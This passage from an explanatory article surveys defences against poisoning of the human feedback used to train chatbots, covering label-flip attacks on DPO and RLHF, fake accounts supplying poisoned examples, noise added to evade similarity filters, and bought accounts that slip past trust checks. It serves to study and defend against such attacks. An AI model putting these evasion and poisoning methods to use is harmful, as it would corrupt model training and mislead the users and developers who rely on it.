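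*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a similar problem when hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. One defence ignored contributors whose updates to the model were too similar. It worked perfectly against identical fake hospitals, even when they made up 60% of the participants. But once each fake hospital added random noise, the fakes looked less alike than the real hospitals, which had all learned from similar medical data. Honest users of a chatbot may also agree because they are right, so a filter that penalises similarity can remove them.

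### Training that tolerates false votes

Developers could instead accept that some votes are false and limit the damage. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides most existing methods into two groups. Some assume a particular pattern of errors, such as a known share of reversed labels, which may be unrealistic. Others are built for the worst possible data, which can make them too cautious. Most were also designed for random mistakes, not for an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse.

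Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a version of DPO for deliberate attacks. It doesn't try to work out which votes are false. For each pair of answers, it calculates how much a reversed label could affect training:

impact = β × (distance between the two answers)

Here β is the DPO setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The distance measures how much the answers differ in the software's numerical description of them. The developer estimates K, the largest number of votes an attacker could have reversed, and removes the K pairs with the greatest impact. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

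The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels reversed, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting model's preferences diverged from those of a model trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. When the attack targeted the pairs with the greatest impact, ordinary DPO diverged by 0.155. Removing the K pairs cut this to 0.018, and giving them less weight cut it to 0.064.

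This was close to an ideal case, since the attacker targeted the same pairs the defence was designed to remove. Against an attacker trying to teach the model something specific, the method reduced divergence by only 9.3%, or 4.9% for the softer version, compared with a simpler safeguard that kept the model near its starting point. When the attacker reversed fewer labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack because it discarded honest votes. The guarantees also fail if the developer sets K too low, and they apply to a much simpler model than a chatbot.

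In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues proposed a defence for models that keep learning from new comparisons. It raises the estimated scores of answers so that the model keeps trying some that false votes may have marked down, which gives honest raters more chances to correct the mistake. The researchers proved that this works against an attacker who can change only a limited number of votes, but tested it only in simulations. The developer again has to know roughly how strong the attacker is.

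### Caps and separate raters

None of these experiments tested a limit on how much feedback each user can contribute. A cap would make it harder for one person to succeed alone. If an attack needed 100 poisoned examples and each account could supply five per update, the attacker would need 20 accounts. But if the required number of examples stays roughly constant as a service grows, 20 accounts would be enough to attack a much larger service. A cap's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on the price of a new account. Even with a cap of one example per account, nine accounts could have supplied Sun and colleagues' nine examples.

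The closest theoretical work is the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Under this method, casting more votes doesn't directly give anyone more influence, but running more accounts still does.

Filtering by a user's record, as in the BlenderBot 3 research, also remains untested against Hillel and colleagues' attack. Sun and colleagues suggested comparing feedback with that of trusted accounts, but left this for future work. They expected that determined attackers could get around this check by buying or sharing ordinary users' accounts. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to estimate raters' reliability but, like Ilagan's, the method needs several people to judge the same answers.

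Developers could get those overlapping judgments by showing answers to people who didn't write the prompts, much as X asks selected contributors to rate particular notes. This would address the weakness that Hillel and colleagues exploited, because an attacker could no longer decide which answers to reward, though they could still fill the records with strange requests. Raters chosen at random would have no reason to keep favouring the false claim, unless they also believed it or the attacker controlled enough of them. Meta's use of paid annotators already separates prompting from rating to some extent, but none of these studies measured how much protection this gives.

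In their original attack, Baumgärtner and colleagues used the same poisoned dataset to train the chat model's responses and the reward model's preferences. They also tested using a separate dataset for each model, which made the attack less effective because a poisoned example could no longer influence both.
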